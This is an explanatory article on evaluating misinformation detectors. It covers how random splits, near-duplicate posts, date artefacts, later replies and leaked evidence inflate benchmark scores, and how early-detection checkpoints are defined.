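# Real-time and retrospective evaluation of misinformation detectors

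## What a detector is and how it is usually tested

A misinformation detector is a computer system that judges whether a post, an article or a claim is false or misleading. Demand for detectors comes largely from the gap between the amount of content online and the amount that people can check. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's more than 400 fact-checking organisations together produce about 110,000 checks a year, or roughly 300 a day across all languages and platforms. Researchers usually test a detector on an archive of past items that someone has already checked. In use, the detector has to judge new items while people are still sharing them, often before anyone has checked them. How well an archive score predicts performance on new items depends on details of the test that a single percentage leaves out.

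Some writers use "misinformation" for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm, and "disinformation" for deliberate ones. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, records this distinction along with a wider use of "misinformation" that covers all false and misleading information. The wider usage suits detectors, because a detector can rarely establish from a post what its author intended. "Fake news" is narrower. One definition, cited in *Advanced Machine Learning Techniques for Fake News (Online Disinformation) Detection* (Choraś, Demestichas and colleagues, 2021), limits it to news articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false". The word "verifiably" matters for testing, because an item can enter an archive only after somebody has verified it.

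In October 2026, the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* reported a typical result in *测试中AI系统判断真假新闻准确率较高* (Liu [刘], 2026). A detector from the Koneru Lakshmaiah Education Foundation in India had reached an accuracy of more than 98% on two datasets. The detector uses a transformer encoder, a neural network that represents each word in the context of the words around it. A "deer hunting" optimisation algorithm, a search procedure modelled on hunters pursuing deer, adjusts the model's parameters automatically. The system removes web addresses and punctuation from the text before the model processes it. The team has not yet tested the detector on real social media content. It plans to do so to find out whether the detector can distinguish deceptive posts from legitimate reports that closely resemble them, which is a large part of what a platform would need it to do.

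### The signals a detector uses

Detectors use an item's content, the way it spreads, or evidence published by others, and some combine these. The Indian detector uses text alone, so it cannot spot a doctored image, a deepfake video or a caption that contradicts its picture.

Content-based detection assumes that fabricated and honest writing differ in style. Choraś and colleagues, who surveyed the field as of 2020, list the features that researchers have measured: the numbers of verbs, nouns and sentences, the complexity of the language, signs of uncertainty such as question marks, and subjectivity, sentiment, informality and specificity. Neural systems such as the Indian one learn from labelled examples which patterns of wording separate the two classes. Both kinds of detector can run as soon as a post appears because they need only its content. However, style is not a reliable sign of truth,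 since machines and sometimes people can mistake satire for deception, and a careful lie can read like ordinary news.

Spread-based detection uses the record of who passes an item on, in what order, and what they write underneath it. The basic unit is the cascade, the tree of reposts that grows from one original post, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of reposts. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2017), a research brief on Twitter (now X), found that true stories never went deeper than ten reposts while false ones reached a depth of 19, and that more individual users retweeted falsehood than truth at every depth. A detector can learn from such differences. Researchers also add the reputation of the source and the credibility of the accounts that repost an item. All of this except the source's reputation builds up only as people react, so a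 post that is one minute old has almost none of it.

Evidence-based detection, or automated fact-checking, compares a claim with outside sources. The system picks out a statement worth checking, retrieves relevant documents, and classifies the claim by whether they support it. A common training set is FEVER, which holds more than 185,000 claims that its makers generated from Wikipedia and checked against it. Saju and colleagues note that the wording of a claim often influences models trained on such data, so a detector designed to weigh evidence can rely on style instead.

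A tweet from 2016 shows how these signals differ. Choraś and colleagues describe how Eric Tucker photographed a long row of buses in the centre of Austin, Texas, and tweeted that they had brought in people to protest against Donald Trump, then president-elect. Tableau Software had in fact hired the buses for a conference of more than 13,000 people. A content-based detector would have had very little to go on, because the buses were real and nothing in the wording marked the claim as false. A spread-based detector would eventually have had plenty of data, since users retweeted the post at least 16,000 times and shared it more than 350,000 times on Facebook, but by then many people had already seen the claim. An evidence-based detector could have settled the matter only once a retrievable page explained who had hired the buses.

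### How an archive comes together

Most archives are built from claims and verdicts published by fact-checking sites. Builders who want to study spread also go back to a platform to gather the posts that carried each claim and the reactions to them. They then convert the verdicts into a common set of labels and divide the items into training data, from which the detector learns, and test data, on which they score it. Many use a random split, while others use a chronological split, which keeps the newest items for the test. This choice can change the score considerably.

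Saju and colleagues' archive is a good example because they report the numbers at most stages. They began with X-Fact, a multilingual collection of 43,483 claims up to 2020, and added about 51,000 newer claims from a feed of fact-checks that carry ClaimReview, a tagging format that Google and the Duke Reporters' Lab created in 2015 to make fact-checks machine-readable. Keeping only claims from recognised fact-checking organisations reduced the newer batch to 43,938. They then used two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to remove claims whose text gave too little information to assess. This removed a little under a quarter of each batch, leaving 33,430 older and 34,065 newer claims. They also removed 5,204 claims that depended on a picture or video, and all languages with fewer than 100 claims. The final archive has 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024.

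Each fact-checking organisation has its own rating scale, so the team mapped all the verdicts to five labels running from False to True. For example, PolitiFact's "pants on fire!" became False and "half-true" became Partly False/Misleading. Some fact-checkers publish a long explanation with no rating, and turning that into a label takes judgement.

Each of these steps is reasonable, but each makes the archive less like a platform. Fact-checkers first chose which claims to check. The filters then removed claims that were vague, relied on images, or were in a language with few examples, all of which are common on platforms. A detector's archive score therefore measures its performance on claims that were checkable and that someone thought worth checking.

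### The basic scores

Researchers calculate the usual scores from a confusion table, which counts how often each detector output occurs with each true label. The invented numbers below describe a detector tested on 1,000 items, of which 100 are false.

| | Detector flags the item | Detector passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| True items | 8 | 892 | 900 |
| Total | 96 | 904 | 1,000 |

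Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector gets right. Here it flags 88 false items and correctly leaves 892 true ones unflagged, out of 1,000 items, so its accuracy is 98%. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, 88 of 96, or about 92%. Recall is the share of false items that the detector catches, 88 of 100, or 88%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.90 for the false items and 0.99 for the true items. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.94, so the small class counts as much as the large one. A detector that passed all 1,000 items would catch no false ones, yet its accuracy would be 90%, while its macro-F1 would be about 0.47.

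The table also helps interpret the 98% accuracy in the news report, which Liu explains as meaning that the system will miss only one or two fake stories in every 100 news items. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so some or all of the mistakes could instead be true stories that the detector wrongly flagged. Liu's explanation would be about right for the detector in the table, which misses 12 false items per 1,000 items checked, but only 100 of those 1,000 are false, so it misses about one in eight. Working out how many fakes the Indian system misses would require its recall or its confusion table.

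If a detector can decline to answer, its evaluation should also report the share of items it answers. Saju and colleagues tested five language models from the 2023–2024 generation. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.31%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. A smaller model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, reached 62.73% and declined only 10.36%. Which of the two would be more useful depends on what happens to the unanswered claims.

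Comparing scores across archives is even riskier. *BiSplit-DistilBERT* (2026) introduced a lightweight detector that stops reading an article once its confidence passes a threshold, and reported accuracies of 99, 94.8, 91.5 and 85% on four datasets, one of which contains question-answering data rather than news. The same design's accuracy thus varied by 14 points with the test material. Gautam (2026), in *Indore IIM Researchers Develop AI Model To Detect Fake News*, reported 79% for a different system on the 72,095 items in the WELFake dataset. This does not show that the Indore system is worse than the one with 98%, since nobody has reported results for both on the same items.

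All these scores also count each item once, however many people saw it. The detector in the table could have caught 88 obscure falsehoods and missed the 12 that reached a large audience. One of the measures Xiong and colleagues suggest for information integrity is exposure-weighted accuracy, which would count an error on a widely seen post more heavily.

### Retrospective tests, live tests and replay

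A retrospective evaluation scores a detector on an archive that researchers collected and labelled after the event. It takes few resources, anyone with the data can repeat it, and researchers can compare several detectors fairly on the same items. Nearly all the figures quoted so far come from tests of this kind. Their particular risk is hindsight leakage, where the test contains information that did not exist when the detector would have had to decide. For example, an archived copy of the Austin bus post might come with thousands of replies, some linking to the correction.

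In a live evaluation, the detector classifies new content as it appears, before the truth is settled. Information from the future cannot leak into the test, but researchers must wait for verdicts before computing a score, and many items will never receive a verdict. Nobody can repeat the same test later, because the stream of content will have changed.

In a replay test, researchers feed the detector an archive in time order, giving it only what was available at each moment. For the bus post, it would get the text and photographs first, then the replies one by one, and the explanation about the conference only from the hour somebody published it. Replay keeps the convenience of an archive and removes much of the leakage, provided that the archive has reliable timestamps for everything, including the evidence. It cannot restore material that the archive's builders filtered out or that users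 deleted before collection began. It also cannot show how readers would have responded to a warning, since none appeared at the time.

### The life of a false post

In the simplest case, a false post goes through five steps. Someone posts it. A person or monitoring system notices it. A user report or a detector flags it. A fact-checker, a moderator or an automated system judges it. Finally, the platform or the author corrects it by labelling it, publishing a correction, limiting its distribution or removing it. Tucker, for example, deleted his tweet and posted a picture of it marked as false. Archives usually preserve the post and the verdict, but often have little information about when the steps in between happened. The delay that matters to readers runs from the first step to the last, because they keep seeing the uncorrected post until then.

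The best-known measurement of how quickly people see posts is *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023), which tracked the impression counts that Twitter had begun to publish for each tweet. On average, impressions per second peaked 72 seconds after posting. The median half-life, the time a tweet takes to collect half its total impressions, was about 80 minutes. After 24 hours, about 95% of tweets were no longer gaining a relevant number of impressions.

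Pfeffer and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary. It covers tweets in general, most of which never spread far, and a false post that goes viral may well circulate for longer. Saju and colleagues apply the figures to false information and write that it gets 95% of its impressions within 24 hours, but the original 95% is a share of tweets, not of impressions. If a tweet has the median half-life of 80 minutes and ends up with 10,000 impressions, a label added after 80 minutes comes too late for 5,000 of them.

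Whole stories last longer than single tweets, because people keep sharing them and posting them afresh. In *The spread of true and false news online* (*Science*, 2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral followed about 126,000 rumour cascades that some three million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, whereas the truth rarely reached more than 1,000. Their earlier brief on the same study reports that the truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a cascade depth of ten. These figures compare groups of stories, and many false posts barely spread. But platforms most need to catch the small fraction that spreads widely, and they have the least time to do so.

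Attention lasts longer on some platforms than on others. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) compared YouTube videos on controversial topics with the tweets about them, and measured how many days each took to reach half its day-120 total. The tweets about a video tended to tail off much sooner than its views, which rarely fell to zero even near the end of the four months. A correction that comes after two days would miss nearly all the audience of an ordinary tweet, but could still reach many viewers of a video.

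### The same detector on a live stream

If the Indian team's detector moved unchanged from its two datasets to a platform's stream of new posts, it would meet the jokes, fragments, screenshots and half-checkable remarks that archive builders tend to remove. False items would probably make up a much smaller share of the stream, which would lower precision even if the detector were as good as before. If the team added replies, reposts or retrieved evidence as signals, little of any of them would be available in the first minutes. Topics and wording would drift away from the training data, and the verdicts that could reveal this would arrive late, or never for posts that no fact-checker picks up. Processing time doesn't affect an archive score, but on a live platform people would keep seeing a post while the detector processed it. The two kinds of error would also do unequal harm. Xiong and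 colleagues point out that misses allow harm to grow while false alarms erode users' trust. They add that attackers can easily reword their content and probe for the detector's limits, while defenders need more resources to verify it. Once the platform acted on the detector's output, a flag would change how far a post travels, and with it the data later used to judge whether the flag was right.

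## How random splits inflate scores

A detector on a live platform can learn only from posts that are already published and checked. A random split of an archive breaks this condition because it can put a March post in the test data and April posts about the same story in the training data. The detector has then trained on the story and its verdict before it classifies the March post, which is one form of hindsight leakage.

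*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), a classification of such errors across the sciences, lists duplicates shared by the training and test data separately from "temporal leakage", where the test data include items older than the training data. In misinformation archives, information from the future usually comes from near-copies of the test posts, from replies and reposts that users added later, or from web pages written after a fact-checker had reached a verdict. A chronological split removes most of the near-copies. It removes far fewer of the late replies and web pages, because those are attached to the test posts themselves.

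Near-copies are common because people repeatedly paste the same rumour. Suppose five accounts post almost the same false sentence, and researchers put a random 70% of all posts in the training data. If one copy is in the test data, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is 1 − 0.3⁴, or more than 99%. The detector can then get the test copy right by recognising the sentence. On a live platform, all five copies might appear within an hour, before anyone labelled them. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, found such copies in Twitter 16, a widely used benchmark (a standard dataset for comparing systems). A false tweet about Steve Jobs's adoption has 12 exact duplicates and five near-duplicates in that dataset, so the word "steve" practically guarantees the label "false".

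### Four benchmarks under two splits

In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) measured how much the choice of split matters for rumour detection, the task of separating unverified claims from ordinary posts. They used the four most popular benchmarks. Twitter 15 and Twitter 16 contain 1,490 and 818 tweets, of which they kept about half to have two classes. PHEME has 5,802 tweets about nine breaking news events, such as the unrest in Ferguson and the Ottawa shooting. Weibo has 4,664 Chinese posts, about half of them rumours exposed by the platform's own debunking service and the rest non-rumours from Chinese media.

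Their simplest model was logistic regression, which gives each word or short phrase a weight and adds up the weights. They also used BERT, a transformer pretrained on general text, and a BERT-style model pretrained on social media posts. They trained each model on 70% of the posts, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, first with a random split and then with a chronological one.

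| Benchmark (posts in chronological test) | Logistic regression | BERT | Social media BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 (148) | 85.0 → 56.4 | 87.9 → 52.9 | 90.4 → 57.4 |
| Twitter 16 (82) | 89.3 → 48.7 | 91.5 → 47.2 | 89.3 → 45.1 |
| PHEME (1,161) | 80.9 → 63.9 | 84.8 → 73.7 | 85.0 → 71.6 |
| Weibo (933) | 90.1 → 77.9 | 91.2 → 87.5 | 92.5 → 88.5 |

Guessing between two classes gives about 50, so on the Twitter benchmarks all three models fell from apparently strong results to little better than chance. On Weibo, BERT lost less than four points. (The precision and recall printed beside its random-split score are both above 92, so 91.2 may be a misprint for 92.2.)

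### Does the gap measure drift?

Mu and colleagues attribute the falls in performance to concept drift. They argue that news events change the topics of rumours, and a detector trained on old topics fails on new ones. The experiment shows that random splits overstate performance on later posts. It is less certain that the size of the gap measures drift, because the two splits also differ in several other ways.

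Near-duplicate posts are the obvious possible cause of the inflated scores. The team counted the test posts that differed from some training post by no more than about 20 characters. These made up 14 to 30% of the random test sets and 2 to 7% of the chronological ones, and BERT got almost all of them right. The published counts also make it possible to recompute BERT's accuracy on the random test set without the near-duplicates.

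| Benchmark | Near-duplicates in random test | Accuracy, random test | Same, without near-duplicates | Accuracy, chronological test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 35 of 149 | 91.9% | 89.5% | 57.4% |
| Twitter 16 | 26 of 83 | 94.0% | 93.0% | 58.5% |
| PHEME | 181 of 1,161 | 87.1% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| Weibo | 129 of 933 | 93.0% | 92.4% | 89.4% |

Removing near-verbatim copies lowers scores by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, so the copies directly account for only a small part of the gap on the Twitter benchmarks and PHEME. Other kinds of overlap are less visible. A post that retells a known story in different words passes the 20-character filter, but the detector can still recognise the names in it.

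Small test sets add noise. With 148 posts and an accuracy of 57%, the usual 95% margin is about 8 points either way, and with the 82 posts of Twitter 16 it is about 11. Both margins are far too small to explain a fall of 35 points. But the uncertainty is larger than these margins, because posts about the same rumour tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, and a chronological test covers a single period with a limited number of rumours. The reported spreads for chronological splits don't include this extra uncertainty, because they come from retraining on the same posts five times.

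A more serious problem is that the builders of Twitter 16 and Weibo collected rumours and non-rumours from periods that do not overlap. Splitting either dataset at one date would have produced a test set with a single class. The team therefore sorted each class by date separately and used the newest fifth of each for testing. The resulting split is not fully chronological. If all the rumours came before all the non-rumours, for example, every non-rumour in the training data would be newer than every rumour in the test data.

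When classes come from different periods, a classifier can predict the label from the date. Twitter IDs encode the time of posting, so Pelrine and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first three digits of each tweet's ID. Guessing among the four classes would score about 25, but the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 80.1 on Twitter 15 and came close to the best published system's 92.4 on Twitter 16. A detector that reads the text can infer the date from names in the news. In Twitter 15, no tweet that mentions "Trump" or "Clinton" is labelled "true" or "false"; all are unverified rumours or non-rumours.

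This clue works under a random split because the test posts come from the same weeks as the training posts. Under a chronological split it may stop working, so the score can drop even if false rumours read the same as before. The loss of this artefact probably explains part of the collapse on the Twitter benchmarks. Weibo may have an artefact that survives a chronological split, because its non-rumours come from mainstream media accounts, and the difference in style between newsrooms and private individuals changes little over a few years. BERT's small loss on Weibo is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese rumours drift less.

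This problem is smaller in PHEME. Tweet IDs alone gave 43.5 on its four-class version, against 26.8 for guessing. PHEME also makes it possible to test whether scores fall because an event is unfamiliar or because it is newer than the training data. Mu and colleagues trained their models on all the events but one and tested them on the one left out, so the training data included events from both before and after the test event. Macro-F1 was 63.2 for logistic regression, 70.7 for BERT and 71.4 for the social media model, compared with 63.9, 73.7 and 71.6 under the chronological split. The loss on PHEME therefore seems to occur because the test event is unfamiliar, whether it is older or newer than the training data.

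Pretraining works in the opposite direction. BERT was pretrained after all four benchmarks had appeared, so its training data may have covered the events in the "future" test posts. That would raise its chronological score and make the gap look smaller than it should. Logistic regression, which has no pretraining, lost more than BERT on both PHEME (17 points against 11) and Weibo (12 against 4). This is equally consistent with leakage through pretraining and with BERT generalising better, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

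The rumour experiment used the same proportions for both splits, so the amount of training data did not confound the comparison. Many chronological tests train on less data than the random tests they replace. To control for this, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, adds a test with the rows in random order and training sets of the same sizes as in the chronological test, and attributes only the remaining difference to time. The size of the effect varies with the data. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), which studies predictions of how far cascades will grow, also found that the inflation from random splits depended on the dataset and was especially large on one.

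### Time, event, topic and publisher

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) assembled a much larger archive, which let them vary these factors one at a time. It contains 4.2 million news articles from 488 publishers, covering 2017 to 2022. Each article has its publisher's reliability rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets. They trained a transformer on part of the data and tested it on articles that were new in one respect. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, and depends less than F1 on the mix of classes.

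| What is new in the test articles | Score on familiar kinds of article | Score on the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Year, with familiar publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
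| Other "questionable sources" | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Testing on a different year from the training data lowered the score by 0.13, while testing on right-leaning publishers lowered it by 0.37 when the model had trained only on left-leaning and centrist ones. The drop over time was uneven. A model trained on 2020 articles scored 0.47 on 2020, 0.47 on 2021 and 0.45 on 2022, but 0.34 on 2017. Every model trained on a later year did badly on 2017, and scores closely followed the number of publishers that the training and test years had in common. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect this is due more to differences between the yearly collections than to changes in how publishers write.

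The pandemic did not reduce performance, which seems to contradict the PHEME result, where BERT scored 14 points lower on an unseen event. The labels probably explain most of the difference. An established outlet writes about a new disease much as it wrote about earlier news, and its rating stays the same, so a model that has learned the outlet's style still works. Tweets about a shooting don't come from such a stable source.

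The publisher ratings also limit what the study can show about drift. The team used the ratings as they stood in October 2024, so an article from 2018 has a rating that may not have existed that year. Because each publisher has one fixed rating, the data cannot show changes in which claims are true. The ratings also apply to publishers, not single articles. In a sample of 157 articles that the team read, 30 looked non-credible, and 26 of those came from publishers rated "questionable" or "conspiracy".

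In a further experiment, the team retrained the model using only the most prolific publisher in each reliability category. The loss on unseen publishers rose from about 0.1 to about 0.5, although the training set still held hundreds of thousands of articles. This result is relevant to smaller archives, many of which take their true items from a handful of mainstream outlets. A random split of such an archive puts the same outlets in the training and test sets, so a detector that can do little more than recognise those outlets would score highly.

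### Reposts and replies from later

A chronological test of detectors that use an item's spread needs a date for every repost as well as for every article. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) define such a test, which they call temporality-aware, in *Revisiting Fake News Detection*. Their data record when each article was published, who reposted it and when, and include only users with at least m reposts. Three cut-off times, t_train < t_val < t_test, divide the articles. Training articles were published up to t_train, validation articles (used for tuning) between t_train and t_val, and test articles between t_val and t_test. Reposts accumulate, so the training stage uses only those made by t_train, while the test stage uses all those made by t_test. The list of qualifying users also grows as more users reach m reposts.

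The detector then links articles reposted by the same users. Let E be a table with a row for each user and a column for each article, where each entry counts that user's reposts of that article. The matrix A = EᵀE gives each pair of articles a weight, calculated by multiplying each user's two counts and adding the results over all users. Suppose one user reposts article X in March and article Y (published in May) in July, and t_train is 1 June. If the training graph includes only reposts made before t_train, that user adds nothing to the weight between X and Y in training, and adds 1 in the test. The conventional method builds a single graph from the complete data, so the detector trains with a link that did not exist until July.

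Kim and colleagues retested four existing detectors of this type on two archives, PolitiFact (597 articles) and GossipCop (8,763). F1 fell by up to 8.6 points. The best existing system then scored 84.7 on PolitiFact and 85.7 on GossipCop, while their own detector, DAWN, scored 89.8 and 93.0. DAWN relies on the observation that people who repost very quickly tend to share either only true or only false stories, while later reposts more often connect a true story with a false one, so it learns to give less weight to links based on late reposts.

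These drops are much smaller than those on the Twitter benchmarks, and their cause is just as hard to identify. The PolitiFact test set has only about 120 articles, so each one changes accuracy by nearly a point. Dates also help predict the labels in these archives. In the experiment by Pelrine and colleagues, the first two digits of the tweet IDs alone gave an F1 of 77.3 on PolitiFact and 65.8 on GossipCop, compared with about 50 for guessing.

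More importantly, the setting keeps future information out of training but not out of the test. If the test period lasts 100 days, the detector classifies an article from the first day using up to 100 days of reposts. A platform that wanted to limit the article's spread would have to decide much earlier. The setting also supplies the verdict on every article published by t_train, as if fact-checkers worked instantly.

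Replies are a more direct source of hindsight, because users often write the verdict in them. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested detectors that use replies, user profiles or images along with the post. They used five archives and three splits: random, forward (train on the oldest posts, test on the newest) and backward (the reverse). On Twitter 15, a network that models the reply tree had 83.8% accuracy with the random split, 41.5% with the forward split and 49.8% with the backward split. Random guessing among the four classes gave 24.0%.

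On Weibo 16, the same Weibo archive as in the 2023 experiment, a transformer that reads the post and its comments scored 95.5% with a random split and 94.6% with a forward split. The comments may have given away the labels, so the small drop does not show that comments make a detector robust to new topics. When the team removed the posts and left only the comments, the forward score was still 93.8%, and the comments under false rumours contained many words such as "false", "really?" and "truth". A post in this archive has 804 comments on average, and many of them may date from after the debunking. Splitting the posts by date does not remove these comments, because they belong to the test posts. Researchers would have to exclude any comments made after the moment of decision.

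The 2024 team concludes that current detectors depend too heavily on the post and neglect its context. This fits the Twitter data, where removing the post's text cut a simpler model's score from 73.9% to 38.3% on a random split of Twitter 15, but it does not fit the results for the comment-reading transformer on Weibo. The team also reports a strong correlation (r = 0.865) between accuracy and the share of vocabulary common to the training and test data. Some of that correlation reflects differences between archives, because it pools the four-class Twitter archives, which are small and hard, with the larger two-class ones.

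The direction of the split also affected scores, but which direction scored higher depended on the dataset. The comment-reading transformer scored 94.6% forward and 79.2% backward on Weibo 16, but 85.0% forward and 94.0% backward on Weibo 20, a newer archive of the same kind. Detectors that aged steadily would not produce this pattern, which seems more likely to come from which rumours fell into which period.

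### Evidence written after the verdict

An evidence-based detector needs pages that support or contradict a claim, and for a new falsehood the contradicting page often does not exist. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a false claim that vaccine makers might kill 500,000 sharks to produce COVID-19 shots. Reputable outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but nobody had a reason to publish a page saying that vaccine production would spare the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false premise about vaccines and squalene, an oil harvested from sharks, and their article then became the counter-evidence that had been missing.

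The team studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that contradicted the claim by itself in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to establish where the claim came from, for example a satirical article or a misread law, and then show that the source did not support it. A system that searches the web with the wording of a claim is poorly equipped to trace and check sources this way.

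Many archives avoid this difficulty by accident, because their builders search the web for each claim long after the fact-check, and the search returns the fact-check or pages that repeat it. Glockner and colleagues call this leaked evidence, meaning evidence with information that existed only after somebody had verified the claim. They searched MultiFC, a large archive with evidence gathered through Google, for web addresses and phrases that suggest a leak, such as "hoax". They found leaked evidence for 11,267 of 16,244 false claims, or 69.7%. They then read the evidence for 100 of the claims in which the automatic search had found no leak, and 32 had leaked evidence. Only five of the 100 had refuting evidence and no leak. Combining the automatic search with the manual checks puts the true share at roughly 77%.

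They then trained BERT to predict the verdict. On the PolitiFact claims in the archive, macro-F1 was 59.7 where evidence had leaked and 25.6 where it had not. Over all test claims, the model given only the evidence snippets scored 52.0, against 52.6 for the model given both claim and evidence, so the claim itself added little. The Snopes results are harder to interpret because most of the claims are false, more so among those with leaked evidence. Macro-F1 there was slightly higher without leaks (33.0 against 30.6), although accuracy was 11.5 points lower. To rule out the difference in labels, the team also ran the model on identical claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence, and the effect of leakage remained.

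Splitting the claims chronologically does not fix these problems, because each test claim can still be paired with evidence published after it, so the evidence needs its own cut-off date. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) applies several filters to AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, before splitting it by claim date into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data. It removes evidence that points back to fact-checking sites, drops duplicates that share a web address or have nearly identical text, and recovers publication dates for the evidence pages. The dates are needed because a list of fact-checking sites will miss copies of the verdict elsewhere, such as the Pinterest page that was one of the leaks in MultiFC. *LiveFact* (2026) builds the cut-off into the task. For each event, it prepares three sets of evidence, ending three days before the headline's date, on that date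 and three days after it, and scores a model on each.

### What current papers do

Researchers have known about most of these problems for some years, but practice has changed slowly. Mu and colleagues listed 20 rumour-detection papers from 2020 to 2022 that used random splits. In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2023) surveyed 248 well-cited papers on misinformation detection and found that evaluation was often not independent of training.

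The benchmarks with the worst date problems remain in use. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 datasets and repeated the date-only test wherever dates or tweet IDs were available. Twitter 15 and Twitter 16 again stood out, and the team advises against using them without explicitly addressing the problem. Only a small fraction of the 75 datasets include dates, so most cannot be split chronologically. The team also had GPT-4 judge the tweets without training it on these datasets, so that it could not learn their quirks. It scored 66.5 on Twitter 15 and 55.8 on Twitter 16, while a classifier that saw only the date scored over 80 on both.

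Checks of this kind are easy to run, and some recent work builds on them. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a popular fake news corpus by testing how well a model does with metadata alone or with very few training examples, reasoning that success at either casts doubt on the benchmark. Papers that propose new detectors are less consistent in guarding against inflated scores. *Towards Robust and Realible Multimodal Misinformation Recognition with Incomplete Modality* (2025) trains on three randomly chosen PHEME events and tests on the others, so the test events are at least new to the model. *CausalMamba* (2025) describes its split of Twitter 15 only as 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test.

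*RumorGuard* (November 2026) still reports results on Weibo, Twitter 15 and Twitter 16. It reports an accuracy of 83.7% on Twitter 15 for one of its comparison systems, Bi-GCN, the reply-tree network from the 2024 study. Mu and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy, 83.8%, with a random split, but 41.5% when the test tweets were newer than the training tweets.

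## When the clock starts in early detection

Tests of early detection cut off each conversation at several checkpoints, excluding later replies, to measure how much accuracy a detector loses by deciding sooner. Researchers count these checkpoints from a starting point called time zero, so a claim such as "detected within four hours" depends on both. Papers usually explain their checkpoints much more carefully than their time zero.

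### Scoring at checkpoints

*A Unified Contrastive Transfer Framework with Propagation Structure* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. A checkpoint is either a number of replies or a number of hours since the first post. For each checkpoint, the test program gives the detector every conversation in time order up to that point, the detector classifies each one, and the researchers compute one macro-F1 over all test items. They then plot the scores against the delay.

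Suppose someone posts at 09:00 and replies arrive at 09:04, 09:20, 10:30 and 15:00. At a one-hour checkpoint, the detector has the post and the first two replies. At a three-reply checkpoint, it also has the third reply, which on a live platform would not exist until 10:30. A viral post might get three replies within seconds, and an obscure one might never get them, so a reply count cannot be converted into a delay without the timestamps.

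Lin and colleagues tested detectors of COVID-19 rumours in languages with few labelled examples. Their own system came close to its final score after about 50 posts when trained mainly on Twitter data, and after about four hours when trained mainly on Weibo data. Conversations average about 1,015 posts in their English collection and 46 in their Cantonese collection, so a 50-post checkpoint covers a small share of an average English conversation but often includes an entire Cantonese one.

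The curves usually start low and rise, but not always smoothly. In the tests reported in *RumorGuard*, all the systems were relatively weak when they had only the source post, and several competing systems got slightly worse on Twitter 16 after 12 hours. *RumorGuard* attributes the decline to noise from later comments, and Lin and colleagues explain fluctuations in their own curves the same way. On a benchmark as small as Twitter 16, a slight dip could also be chance.

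### Reading one curve

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments*, tested a detector that compares the sentiment of a post with the sentiment of its comments. The detector sorts comments into 25 groups, one for each of the first 24 hours and one for everything later. They scored it with the post alone, with comments from the first 1, 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, and with all comments. The table gives macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the post alone and for all comments, and describes the one-hour result.

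| Dataset | Posts in the test | Post alone | First hour of comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME16 (tweets on breaking news) | 60 | 51.5 | Close to the final score | 67.5 |
| TW1516 (Twitter 15 and 16 merged) | 293 | 49.4 | Close to the final score | 80.0 |
| RE19 (Twitter and Reddit) | 81 | 34.0 | Below the final score | 42.7 |

On the first two datasets, the curve jumps during the first hour and then stays almost flat. Later comments may add nothing useful, or there may be few of them to read, since most posts in these datasets received many of their replies within the first hour and more than 80% of all comments arrived within a day. The curve therefore does not show that a detector needs only an hour of comments. The team also removed posts without any comments, so the curve does not cover posts that nobody answered.

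The size of the first jump is also uncertain. The detector's score for the post alone comes from a variant without the component that combines text and sentiment, so the jump reflects both the comments and that component. On TW1516, RoBERTa, a standard text classifier, scored 63.4 from the post alone, 14 points more than the sentiment detector. The comments and the rest of the system added about 17 points over RoBERTa's score, compared with the 31-point jump in the table.

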